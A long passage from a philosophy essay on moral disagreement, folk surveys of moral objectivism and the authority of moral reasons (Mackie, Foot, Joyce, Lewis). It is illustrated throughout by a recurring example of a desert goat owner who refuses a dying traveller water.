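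In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) distinguishes several arguments from disagreement. He thinks that some clearly fail, and that others present a challenge but give us no reason to believe that realists cannot meet it. A realist can reply that people often have a stake in moral questions. Slaveholders could keep their fortunes with a clear conscience if they believed that slavery was permissible, whereas few people gain anything from a mistake about the moons of Jupiter. We should therefore expect more disagreement about morality than about astronomy, even if both concern independent facts. This explanation fits the owners of a desert well, but it is less helpful in the case of the birds, because the Hopi adults had little to gain from the game.

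### Seven rules in sixty societies

Striking examples do not tell us how much moral codes differ overall. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested a theory that morality consists of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard seven kinds of behaviour as morally good:

- helping kin
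- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting prior possession

The researchers searched over 600 ethnographic sources on 60 societies for passages about ethics. They recorded whether each kind of behaviour appeared and whether people considered it good or bad. They found 962 moral judgments of the seven behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed he was not afraid of others. Most of the behaviours appeared in most of the societies, in every region of the world.

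Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies. They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven values and had a computer count those words in ethnographic texts, instead of reading every passage. They again found most of the values in most societies, with minor variations between regions and between ways of getting food. Mackie would have expected variations of this kind, though presumably larger ones.

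These studies are good evidence against the idea that a society might admire almost anything. But they looked for seven behaviours taken from the theory, so they cannot show how much of morality lies outside that list. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether theories of this general kind cover the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies. It proposes starting instead from the contents of traditional texts, such as lists of acts that people believed would bring divine punishment.

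The evidence also consists of ethnographers' descriptions, which may reflect what they found worth recording. If an account does not mention fair division, we cannot tell whether the people disliked it, took it for granted or never discussed it with the ethnographer. Counting words adds another problem, because a text may mention bravery often without showing that people approve of it. Alfano and colleagues checked their method against the earlier hand coding, which is reassuring about the counting but does not independently test the seven categories. Curry also worked on both studies.

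### What people agree about

Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity* quotes Curry as saying, "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." The results don't support a claim this strong. People can all value loyalty, bravery and fairness and still disagree about what to do when these conflict. In Chuuk, for example, the thief's boldness in stealing openly seems to have counted for more than the owner's property.

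People can also disagree about who belongs to the group. An earlier survey, listed in the supplement to the study by Curry and colleagues, found moderate to especially high loyalty to the local community in 77 of 83 societies, and to the wider society in 60 of 84. Neither figure shows how people thought they should treat a stranger.

Even complete agreement would not show that a moral belief is true independently of anyone's attitudes. Astronomers in different countries agree about Jupiter's moons because the moons affect what they see through their telescopes, whereas people in different countries agree that sugar tastes pleasant because they have similar tongues. If everyone approves of returning favours, they may all have recognised an independent moral fact, but Street can explain their agreement by the advantages of returning favours. People in many societies also praise deference to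 superiors, but this alone does not make a woman mistaken if she thinks her own society is too deferential.

Agreement matters more if moral truth depends on needs or values. If societies with very different ways of life all approve of fair sharing, this suggests that fair sharing meets needs common to them all, as Copp or Sterelny and Fraser would expect. It is also some evidence that the judgment in favor of fair sharing is standpoint-invariant. But the evidence is indirect, because people may accept a rule out of habit or fear, and the rule may not follow from their values once they have thought those values through.

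An ethnographer who looked for the seven behaviours might find that both desert communities value all of them, even though they disagree about whether to let the traveller drink. Both could praise people who help their families, defend the village and return favours. People in Desert B could even describe refusing water as loyalty to the village and respect for the ownership of the well, while people in Desert A might share it because they expect to need help on the road themselves.

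## What people take moral and aesthetic claims to be

Realists and their opponents disagree about whether there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, but many on both sides assume that ordinary people talk as if there were. The realist David McNaughton argues that people experience moral value as independent of their beliefs and feelings, and that we should presume things are as we experience them until somebody shows otherwise. Mackie agreed that people ordinarily think of moral value as independent in this way, but concluded that they are mistaken.

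For a long time neither side had much evidence. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, complain that philosophers relied on introspection or on what people said in their classrooms. In the last two decades psychologists and philosophers have started asking people directly, though they have found it surprisingly hard to work out the right question.

### Robbery and euthanasia

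Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley published the best-known early study in 2008. They gave American students statements such as the claim that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad. In one experiment, 50 students said whether each statement was true, false, or "an opinion or attitude". In another, 66 students said whether there could be a correct answer about whether each statement was true. Goodwin and Darley also told participants that someone else in the study strongly disagreed with them, and asked what they concluded from this.

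Goodwin and Darley thought that people saw a strong objective component in their core ethical beliefs, but their figures are mixed. *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism* (Pölzler 2016) reports that students chose "an opinion or attitude" in 62% of their answers in the first experiment, and that in 47% of their answers in the second, they said there was no correct answer. Yet when they had to interpret a disagreement, they said in about 70% of their answers that one person was right and the other wrong.

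The answers also depended heavily on the issue. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, cite the study's figures: 83% of answers about robbery were objectivist, compared with 17% about euthanasia. Many students thought there was a truth about robbing a bank but not about abortion. In the second experiment, 65 of the 66 participants gave both kinds of answer.

One explanation is that some participants did not regard abortion as a moral issue. In 2013, Jennifer Wright and colleagues repeated the questions but let people sort the statements into moral and non-moral ones. Large minorities did not consider abortion, or even robbing a bank, a moral issue. But in this study and a later one, the share of objectivist answers ranged from 5% to 85% even among statements that most people considered moral. Wright and her colleagues concluded that people are pluralists, who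 treat some moral questions as objective and others as not. They suggested that this helps to regulate tolerance, since the less willing people are to permit an act, the more objective they take its wrongness to be.

### Judges from other cultures and planets

In Goodwin and Darley's study, the person who disagreed was another participant, presumably from the same university. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) asked what would happen if that person were less familiar. In one of their cases, a man tests a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. An American thinks this is wrong, and someone else thinks it is permissible. That second person is either another American, a member of an isolated warrior people in the Amazon, or an alien from a species that feels no love or pain and wants only to turn everything into pentagons.

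Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one of the judges must be mistaken. The average was 5.4 when both judges were American, 4.4 when one came from the Amazon, and 3.2 when one was an alien. Sarkissian and his colleagues compared this to how people think about the seasons. People normally say "It's summer" without saying where, but they remember that the season depends on the hemisphere when they think about the other one.

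Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that participants thought the judges were assessing different acts. Somebody from a warrior culture might assume that the stabbing was part of a ritual and that the victim had agreed to it. Both judges could then be right without any relativism. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 615 Americans, they found a similar decline, but participants were also much less confident that the alien understood that people dislike being stabbed. The judge's origin still mattered after the researchers adjusted for this doubt, so it did not explain the whole effect.

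They then made the victim an innocent person, stabbed against their will, and the second judge thought that the act was not wrong "even if Americans think it is wrong". Participants could answer that only the first judge, an American, was correct, that both judges were, or that there was no truth of the matter. When the second judge was also American, 82% said that only the first was correct, compared with 74% when the second came from the Amazon and 53% when the second was an alien. In a further experiment, 70% gave this answer when the alien could not feel pain but understood why human beings dislike it, and 48% did when the alien did not understand this either.

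These are good reasons to doubt that most people become relativists whenever they think about a distant culture. However, Sousa and colleagues made several changes at once, so they cannot say which mattered most. They also used very few acts, all extremely unjust, and only American participants. When they described a killing or stabbing that seemed less unjust, such as a father killing a child who was dying of a contagious disease, far fewer people thought it was wrong regardless of local norms.

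In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics* (2018), Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe described cases of moral conflict in which people tended to say that the speakers disagreed but that neither had to be incorrect. This finding challenges a standard objection to simple subjectivism, the view on which the woman from Desert A and the man from Desert B can both speak truly about refusing water. Philosophers often object that if two people disagree about whether an act is wrong, at least one of them must have said something incorrect. If people think of disagreement as Khoo and Knobe's results suggest, a subjectivist does not have to show that one of the two is incorrect. She still has to explain what they disagree about, and the obvious explanation to borrow is the expressivist's, that their attitudes conflict.

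### What the questions measure

Asking whether two people who disagree can both be right tests for absolutism rather than objectivity. A participant might agree with Firth that an act is wrong if an ideal observer would disapprove of it. She would say that one of the two judges is mistaken about the stabbing, because there is only one standard, and the researchers would count her as an objectivist. But on her theory the standard is the ideal observer's reaction, so it depends on an attitude.

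Cultural relativists cause a similar problem. If what is wrong depends on what most people in a culture believe, two Americans who disagree cannot both be right. Pölzler points out that Goodwin and Darley's question about disagreement therefore could not distinguish realists from cultural relativists. The same is true of a well-known study by Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues, in which every five- and seven-year-old thought that only one of two children could be right about whether it was okay to hit and kick others. Drawings showed the two children face to face, so participants had no reason to think they came from different cultures.

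In a 2004 study by Shaun Nichols, participants read about John and Fred, who come from different cultures and disagree about whether it's okay to hit people just because you feel like it. Each says that everyone he knows agrees with him. Across five experiments, between 22% and 42.5% of participants chose a relativist answer, even though Nichols had excluded people who seemed to be relativists about ordinary physical facts. This question distinguishes cultural relativism from absolutism, but it still doesn't distinguish Firth's view from robust realism.

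Asking people whether a moral statement is true also does little to show whether they are subjectivists. A subjectivist can say that "stealing is wrong" is true, because she thinks attitudes make it true. Goodwin and Darley also counted participants as subjectivists if they said that they might be mistaken and the person who disagreed with them correct. But an astronomer might say the same about the mass of a planet without being a subjectivist about it.

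Only a few researchers have tried to test specifically for response-dependence. Nichols and Trisha Folds-Bennett asked children aged four to six whether grapes were yummy "for some people" or "for real", and whether they had been yummy before there were any people. They asked similar questions about whether it was good for one monkey to help another, and concluded that children do not think of goodness as response-dependent. Pölzler objects that a child could distinguish being good from being yummy without having a view about more complicated responses, such as the approval of an ideal observer. That seems right, and a five-year-old probably could not answer questions about ideal observers.

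### Pölzler and Wright's redesigned study

Pölzler and Wright (2019) tried to avoid these problems in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* by teaching participants some metaethics first. They explained the difference between making a moral judgment and making a claim about the nature of morality, and tested whether people had understood it. They surveyed 172 Americans, some students and some recruited online, and excluded 55 for reasons such as rushing or copying explanations from Wikipedia. The remaining 117 spent about 45 minutes on the survey on average.

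Participants answered questions about morality in general and about specific statements on topics such as abortion, the death penalty and adultery. They could choose realist answers, including one on which moral facts depend on God, or answers that matched cultural relativism, individual subjectivism, error theory or a form of expressivism. If they said that only one of two people from the same culture was right, they then considered the same disagreement between people from different cultures.

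Excluding a question about whether moral statements can be true or false at all, 77% of the general answers and 88% of the answers about particular statements were anti-realist. Half the participants were consistently anti-realist, and none were consistently realist. Many seemed to think that moral truth depended on both personal and cultural beliefs. One participant wrote that morality depends on "a person's personal opinion and the culture they grew up in". Pölzler and Wright call this combination anti-realist pluralism.

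The results depend heavily on how researchers classify answers. Earlier researchers had counted as a realist anyone who said that only one of two disagreeing people from the same culture was right. When Pölzler and Wright did the same, the share of realist answers about particular statements rose from 11% to 40%. How they classify moral facts that depend on God's commands matters less. If these facts count as non-objective, as they do in Pölzler and Wright's review of the field, the anti-realist shares become 87% and 92%.

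However, the participants did not seem to have very settled views. The table shows how the same people answered four questions about morality in general. It leaves out answers that fitted error theory or expressivism.

| What participants had to do | Realist, including God's commands | Depends on the culture | Depends on the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a theory | 32% | 27% | 7% |
| Compare morality with something else | 21% | 46% | 28% |
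| Choose a metaphor for moral facts | 24% | 53% | 19% |
| Interpret a disagreement | 14% | 19% | 47% |

Hardly anybody chose individual subjectivism when it was stated as a theory, but almost half gave the answer that corresponds to it when asked about a disagreement. Only 18 of the 117 people chose the same position in all four tasks. This makes it doubtful that most of them had a particular theory in mind, although they leaned away from realism in every task.

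Some answers may also have been about where moral beliefs come from. The most popular metaphor was that moral facts are "cultural inventions". Somebody might choose it because societies invent moral codes, and still think that some codes are better than others whatever anyone believes. The participant who mentioned personal opinion and culture could have been explaining why people's moral views differ, and a realist could accept that explanation.

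Only 2% of the answers about refusing to hire someone because of their race were realist in Pölzler and Wright's study, whereas 82% of the participants in the study by Sousa and colleagues thought that only one of two Americans who disagreed about an unjust killing or stabbing was right. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge that they included no statements about murder or rape, and that their instructions may have made people more reflective. They also offered more anti-realist than realist answers, which could have raised the anti-realist share if some people chose carelessly. Their study gave no option for response-dependence, so people who held such a view had to choose something else.

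### Jokes and associations

Realists can reply that people's answers to questions about metaethics don't matter. Enoch thinks the way people argue and deliberate reveals their commitments, even if they sincerely call themselves relativists. One of his tests uses a joke about a child who is glad he doesn't like spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's disgusting. The joke works because spinach would not be disgusting to him if he liked it. But suppose a man from Desert A says he is glad he didn't grow up in Desert B, because then he would have refused travellers water, and that is wrong. This doesn't sound like a joke, which suggests that we don't think of wrongness the way we think of the taste of spinach.

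Zijlstra (2021), in *Are People Implicitly Moral Objectivists?*, turned Enoch's three thought experiments into survey experiments. Participants were asked, for example, whether they found jokes of this kind funny, and whether a moral claim would hold even if people thought and lived quite differently. Overall, the results supported the idea that people are moral objectivists.

These tests are less helpful in showing that people believe in attitude-independent moral facts. Lewis, with his rigidified theory, and Blackburn could both say that refusing water would still be wrong if we came to approve of it, and neither should find the man from Desert A funny. So the tests count against simple subjectivism and the cruder kinds of relativism, which helps robust realists but also several of their rivals.

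Wagner, Pölzler and Wright (2021), in *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions*, used a different method to look for implicit commitments and got the opposite result. Their implicit association test measured how quickly people sorted words and phrases using two keys. Moral items such as "injustice" and "being honest" shared a key with social conventions such as "table manners" in one round, and with scientific items such as "conducting measurements" in another. A second version replaced the conventions with personal preferences, such as "favorite food". Psychologists infer that people associate two categories more closely if they sort faster when those categories share a key.

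The results from 213 participants generally leaned towards non-objectivism. But people could associate morality with manners because both are about how to treat others, without having a view on whether either is objective. The researchers tried to prevent this by adding the labels "Subjective" and "Objective" to the categories on the screen. It is unclear how far this helped, since "being polite" and "being honest" are still obviously more alike than "being honest" and "reliable methods". Zijlstra's questions are at least about what would make a moral claim true, so they seem better suited to finding out what people are committed to.

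### Sounding tolerant

People may also give relativist answers because they want to seem tolerant. Moss and colleagues showed 210 Americans a survey response by "John", who said either that there can be at most one correct answer to a moral disagreement or that each person can be correct by their own moral standards. Participants thought the relativist John was more tolerant and empathetic, had a better moral character and would be a better friend or neighbour. A second study, in which 200 people each judged both responses, had similar results, except that participants thought the objectivist took morality more seriously.

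In later studies, the effect depended on the issue and on whether the speaker agreed with the participant. This makes sense, because tolerance of disagreement is more reassuring from an opponent than from an ally. Participants also changed their answers when researchers asked them to give the answers that would most impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them. But only telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no detectable effect. So people know how relativist answers come across to others, but there is little evidence that this explains what they say in ordinary surveys.

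In a supplementary version of the study, they had the speakers say explicitly that their view applied to all moral issues, and 42% of participants still thought that at least one speaker meant only some of them. This is more worrying for the whole field, because if so many people misunderstand a plain statement about morality as a whole, we should be cautious about inferring what people mean when they agree with one.

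### Beauty

Kant thought that a person who calls a rose beautiful demands that everyone agree. In *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (2019), Florian Cova and colleagues tested whether more than 2,000 people in 19 countries think of beauty this way. Most participants did not treat their own judgments of beauty as right or wrong regardless of disagreement, though the results differed considerably between countries.

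This is evidence against Kant's description of ordinary aesthetic judgment, although he could reply that many people confuse beauty with what they merely happen to like. It is less of a problem for Hume, who expected people to say that there is no disputing about taste but to abandon this principle when somebody ranked Ogilby as Milton's equal. To test his view, researchers would have to ask about works of very unequal quality.

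The answers about beauty resemble those in Pölzler and Wright's study of morality but are quite unlike those Sousa and colleagues received about unjust killings and stabbings. Perhaps people see morality as more objective than beauty only when they think about serious injustice. But the studies used different questions and participants, so the comparison is rough.

### Philosophers

Professional philosophers are more inclined to be realists. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), by David Bourget and David Chalmers, reports the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 philosophers answered. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. On a more detailed question, about 32% favoured naturalist realism, 27% non-naturalism, 21% constructivism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory. Opinion about aesthetic value was much more evenly divided, with about 44% favouring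 the view that it is objective and 41% that it is subjective.

Philosophers understand the options better than most people do, but they don't all use the terms the same way. Copp counts himself as a realist although he thinks wrongness is relative to a society. Some of the 62% may therefore mean by "realism" only that moral claims are sometimes true. More philosophers are realists about morality than about beauty, but this is also hard to interpret, since Hanson argues that the usual reasons for treating the two differently are weak.

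### What lay opinion can settle

If most people do not think of moral truth as attitude-independent, realists cannot use common sense to claim a presumption in their favor. Pölzler and Wright go further and say that any such presumption should favor anti-realists. Their claim depends on their participants having had stable views, which the table gives some reason to doubt. The realist David Brink meant his appeal to common sense as a claim that moral practice presupposes realism, and said it was never "a prediction about the likely results of a Gallup poll". But his claim is partly about how people think and behave, so it needs evidence too.

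The causes of people's answers are another reason for caution. People give more objectivist answers about a moral issue when researchers lead them to believe that more of their society agrees about it. Wide agreement is at least sometimes a sign of an objective fact. But a strong desire to punish someone also makes people's answers more objectivist, and it is hard to see how that desire could be a sign of an objective fact. If such influences undermine objectivist answers, the wish to seem tolerant would equally undermine relativist ones.

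Lay opinion has more bearing on what moral words mean. Mackie's error theory assumes that ordinary moral claims are meant to state truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If they are not, people who make them are not making the error he describes. Pölzler and Wright suspect that moral claims differ in this respect, so that people may mean to state an objective fact when they call murder wrong but not when they call smoking in public places wrong. Philosophers on all sides usually assume that "wrong" works the same way in both cases, and the surveys give them some reason to reconsider.

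Surveys may not settle what moral claims are about. If moral words refer to natural properties the way "water" refers to H2O, as Boyd thinks, people could be talking about something independent of people's attitudes while sincerely denying that they are.

Suppose everyone in both deserts said that refusing a dying traveller water would be wrong no matter how anyone felt about it. It would then be hard to argue that they were only reporting their own disapproval. But they could all be mistaken, just as people once were in believing that the sun went round the Earth.

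## Whether moral standards bind people who do not care

The goat owner in Desert B knows that the traveller will die without water and imagines the death perfectly, but he gives the water to his goats anyway. Suppose he even agrees that this is wrong, because he accepts that an impartial observer would disapprove and that desert villages need people to share. He might still ask why any of that should stop him.

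His question is about authority, a standard's power to give people reasons whether or not they care about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) lists doubts about moral truth and doubts about reasons to be moral as different kinds of scepticism. The goat owner doubts only that he has reasons to be moral. Mackie thought that if morality gives no reasons to people who don't care about it, then moral claims are not true either.

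### Mackie's error theory

As Joyce explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguments for error theory usually have two steps. The first is about what people commit themselves to when they make moral claims, and the second is about whether the world is like that. Mackie's steps are roughly these:

1. Moral claims purport to give people reasons that do not depend on their desires or purposes.
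2. Nothing in the world could give anyone such reasons.

If both claims are right, moral claims are never true. The argument for the first is that if moral requirements did not always give people reasons, someone could reasonably say, "I know it's wrong, but that's nothing to me." Morality also often requires people to do what they don't want to do, so the reasons it is supposed to give can't come from their wants.

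Mackie supported the second step by arguing that objective values would be too strange, or "queer", to believe in. They would require rules of conduct built into the universe, and nothing we know about nature suggests that such rules exist. *The Argument from Queerness* points out that this argument combines several, each aimed at a different feature that objective values supposedly have. The relevant feature here is their authority. A poisoned well can kill a man who doesn't care about poison, but it is harder to see how a fact could give him a reason to act that is unrelated to anything he wants.

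Error theorists have trouble saying what is strange about this without using metaphors. Richard Garner, for example, wrote of "demands as real as trees and as authoritative as orders from headquarters". Joyce suggests that the idea of moral authority may be too mysterious for anyone to state clearly. If he is right, the charge of strangeness is hard to assess. What seems strange also depends on what one already believes in. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce’s Morality*, objects that one of Joyce's more recent arguments against moral facts presupposes that the world contains only physical facts, which non-naturalists deny.

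Instead of appealing to strangeness, an error theorist can defend instrumentalism, the theory that a person's reasons for action ultimately depend on his ends. The herder who wants to reach the coast by Friday has a reason to join the Thursday caravan, and he loses that reason if he decides to stay at home. On this theory, the traveller's thirst gives the goat owner a reason to help only if helping would serve something the owner wants.

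One worry is that reasons for belief do not seem to depend on what anyone wants. A villager who finds dead goats beside a well has a reason to believe that the water is poisoned, even if he would rather not know. Joyce replies that instrumentalists about action need not be instrumentalists about belief. This seems right, but an error theorist who accepts it can't say that a reason is too strange to exist just because it does not depend on anyone's desires.

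Error theorists deny that the goat owner is morally permitted to refuse water, because they don't believe in moral permissions. They don't believe in moral wrongness either, so they think "Refusing water is not wrong" is true in the way that "My dog is not a unicorn" is true. They can still hate what he does and agree that it breaks the rules of Desert A. Some error theorists, called fictionalists, would keep using moral language without asserting moral claims, much as a storyteller talks about unicorns, while others, called abolitionists, would mostly give up moral language.

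*Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes the standard interpretation of Mackie, that he thought moral values would have to be objective to exist at all. Whatever Mackie thought, opponents of the argument can reject either step. Robust realists such as Enoch agree that moral claims purport to give everyone reasons, and think that some do. Korsgaard agrees, but thinks the reasons come from commitments every agent already has. Railton rejects the first step, because he thinks an act can be right or wrong for someone without giving that person a reason. Expressivists reject it too, because they don't think moral claims describe the world as containing objective demands.

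### Joyce's dilemma

Theories that base morality on attitudes seem well suited to explain its authority, since feelings and wants already motivate people. But Joyce argues that these theories face a dilemma about whose attitudes set the standard.

Suppose that one idealised judge sets the moral standard for everybody, as in Firth's theory. The goat owner has no particular interest in how this judge would react, and many other imaginary beings would react to what he does too. In Joyce's example, an ideal observer might disapprove of stealing a newspaper, drunken Vikings might cheer it and samurai might find it dishonourable. It isn't obvious why a thief should care about the ideal observer's reaction and ignore the others, and calling that reaction "moral wrongness" does not make it matter to him.

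A defender of Firth could reply that the choice of judge isn't arbitrary, because people who quarrel over a well want somebody informed and impartial to settle it. This gives anyone who wants to be able to justify himself to others a reason to accept such a judge's verdict, but the goat owner doesn't care about justifying himself. Theories based on needs have a similar problem, because he may not care what his society needs.

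If each person's idealised self sets the standard for that person, the goat owner has more reason to listen to his adviser, who starts from his own concerns. But the woman from Desert A has a different adviser, so each of them may be right by their own standard. The theory then has the same trouble with disagreement as simple subjectivism.

Moral progress also becomes hard to explain. The goat owner's values might change so that he shares his water and feels ashamed of having refused. He has then improved by his new standard but got worse by his old one, and the theory gives him no reason to think the new standard is better. Joyce notes that the same difficulties arise if the standard is relative to a culture instead of an individual.

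Smith could escape the dilemma if he were right that everyone's idealised self would give the same advice. Hopster could escape part of it if people's considered values agreed on a good deal, and most people's values probably do give them reason to save a dying man. The dilemma is therefore most serious for someone whose values would still differ from ours after every correction, and the goat owner is such a person by stipulation.

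A theorist can also hold that a single standard determines what is wrong for everybody, but give up the claim that everybody has reason to follow it. Philippa Foot once defended this position about morality in general.

### Morality and etiquette

Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which apply to people because of what they want, from categorical imperatives, which apply whatever they want. Even philosophers who rejected most of his ethics generally agreed that moral judgments are categorical. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Foot argued that moral judgments have no better claim to be categorical than rules of etiquette do.

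She begins with two ways of using "should". If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, and then learn that he isn't going home as we thought, we take the advice back. But if we say that a man should save a life, we don't take it back when we learn that he doesn't want to. This seems to support Kant, but we also use "should" in the second way when we talk about etiquette and club rules. By the rules of etiquette, a person who receives an invitation in the third person should reply in the third person, even if he thinks the rule is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't take it back when he learns that the member is resigning the next day.

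A rule can therefore apply to people who don't care about it without giving them any reason to follow it. Kant's supporters need to show that moral rules do give everyone reasons, and Foot thinks they have only repeated that they do. She looks for a sense in which people "have to" be moral. A man has to go along if strong men drag him, and someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or suffer for it. But moral duties don't physically force anyone to act, and they are supposed to hold even when there is no penalty for ignoring them. Foot suggests that morality feels inescapable because of how strictly people teach it. Someone can feel as if he is falling without believing that he is moving downwards, and people can likewise feel that they have to do something even if no special kind of necessity exists.

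On this view, the goat owner morally should share his water even if he doesn't care. But he may be right that he has no reason to share it. For Foot, people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and he is not defeating his, so we can convict him of "villainy but not of inconsistency".

A Kantian might object that if people needed a further aim to have a reason to be moral, everyone who acted well would have an ulterior motive. Foot thinks Kant believed this because he assumed that people who do not act from duty are always pursuing their own pleasure or happiness. But a woman who gives a stranger water because she wants him to live is not using him to get something else. Foot points out that charity does not just happen to help others, in the way that honesty may happen to help someone's career, because a charitable person wants the good of others.

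It may still seem dangerous to let morality depend on people's caring about it. Foot replies that the people of Leningrad did not panic at the thought that only their fellow citizens' loyalty stood between them and the German army. She would like people to see themselves as volunteers fighting for liberty and justice. But many of the city's defenders may have believed that they had a duty to stay whatever they wanted, so the example doesn't show that people can manage without believing in such a duty. Foot's view is also little comfort to the traveller, who has to ask for water from someone who does not care about morality.

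Foot later rejected the comparison with etiquette, as Women in Parenthesis' *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives article for teachers* (2021) notes. By the time of *Natural Goodness* she regarded indifference to other people as a defect in a human being, like shallow roots in an oak. This is a deeper criticism of the goat owner than calling him rude. But unlike an oak, he could admit that he is a defective member of his species and ask why that should matter to him.

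### Moral reasons as one kind among others

Copp thinks that a moral judgment bears directly on what to do even if it does not move the person who makes it. He gives the example of Alice, who grew up believing that God demands an eye for an eye. She thinks she has a duty to support capital punishment, but she is so compassionate that she has no desire to, and she campaigns against it. Copp takes such cases to show that motivation is external to moral judgment. The goat owner could therefore sincerely judge that refusing the traveller is wrong and still have no motivation to help.

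Since Copp thinks that moral standards do not need support from rational ones, he can say that the goat owner has a moral reason to share and may have a self-interested reason not to. He denies that moral considerations automatically override all others, so he does not have to say that the goat owner is irrational. But he thinks that when a person's moral beliefs come from their own values, those beliefs bear directly on their rational decisions.

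Copp's view is quite close to Foot's in 1972. Both can say that the moral "should" applies to the goat owner and that he is not necessarily irrational to ignore it. They seem to differ mainly over whether what he ignores is a reason. If every standard supplies its own kind of reason, there are also reasons of etiquette, and the elders of Desert B can have their well-reasons for sending strangers away. Copp can answer that there is a better case for following a justified moral code because it lets people live together. That is a real difference, but the goat owner already accepts that sharing helps people live together and is asking why he should care.

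### Is the goat owner inconsistent?

If Korsgaard is right that valuing anything commits a person to valuing everyone's humanity, the goat owner is inconsistent after all. A more familiar version of this charge is that he would want water himself if he were dying of thirst. But Foot denies that it is inconsistent to want others not to treat us as we intend to treat them. A chess player can consistently want to take her opponent's queen and keep her own. The goat owner would be inconsistent if he believed his thirst would give other people a reason to help him, but he may only hope they would help.

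Korsgaard also replied to Mackie's charge of strangeness by saying that the world obviously contains things that can tell us what to do and make us do it, namely people and other animals. This is a good answer to anyone who finds the idea of a demand mysterious. But Mackie doubted that a demand could give someone a reason that did not depend on his desires. The goat owner can hear the traveller begging without thinking that he has such a reason.

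### What realists have to explain

A robust realist would say that the traveller's thirst is a reason for the goat owner to help, whatever he wants. But if he has no reason to care about the reactions of an ideal observer, he can also ask the realist why he should care about a fact that does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Joyce thinks that realists have more to explain here than people who trace moral demands to our own desires, values and institutions. Copp objects that theories which simply postulate normative properties "leave a mystery at the foundation of our moral thinking."

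The realist can reply that giving someone a reason is different from moving him to act. She claims that the goat owner ought to hand over the water and that the traveller's thirst is the reason, not that the moral facts would make him do it. If he asks for a further reason to pay attention to this one, she can say that he doesn't need one.

The goat owner may not find this convincing, but instrumentalists also have to leave something unexplained. They think he has a reason to water his goats because he wants them to live. If he asked why wanting something gives him a reason to pursue it, they would eventually have to say that it just does. Instrumentalists do have one advantage, since the goat owner's wants help explain what he does, whereas he ignores the reason that realists say he has.

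### Strictly and loosely speaking

Lewis agreed with Mackie that, strictly speaking, there are no genuine values, because they "would have to meet an impossible condition", as he writes in a passage that Joyce quotes. Loosely speaking, Lewis thought, we may still call something a value if it deserves the name imperfectly. His own candidate is whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. *What Would Lewis Do?* quotes him as calling his view "subjectivism with bells and whistles". His theory connects values with motivation, but values that would move us need not move someone with different dispositions.

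People have faced similar choices about other words. "Atom" originally meant something that nobody could divide, and physicists kept the word when they found that atoms have parts. But when people stopped believing in black magic, they concluded that there were no witches, rather than that witches were women who knew a lot about herbs. We could likewise keep the word "value" or conclude that there are no values. Lewis thought the choice was "mainly a matter of temperament", and he was inclined to keep talking about values.

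Joyce infers that there may be no fact about whether the error theorist or someone like Lewis is right. No rule of logic or method requires us to speak strictly rather than loosely, and philosophers have no agreed way to decide which commitments are essential to a concept. The surveys give Joyce's conclusion some support, because people's answers seem too unsettled to show that "wrong" must mean something with authority over everyone.

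However, the inference applies only to people who agree that nothing meets the strict condition. Enoch thinks that some facts give people reasons regardless of what they want. If he is right, Mackie and Lewis are both wrong to deny that such facts exist, whether they speak strictly or loosely.

Mackie and Lewis could agree about what the goat owner wants, what the traveller needs and what each would want after reflection. They could also agree that, strictly speaking, the goat owner has no reason to help that is independent of all desires. Lewis might still call the goat owner's refusal wrong in a loose sense. If Joyce is right, there may be no fact about whether Lewis should call it that. Enoch would say that the goat owner has a reason to give the traveller water and is wrong to think otherwise.
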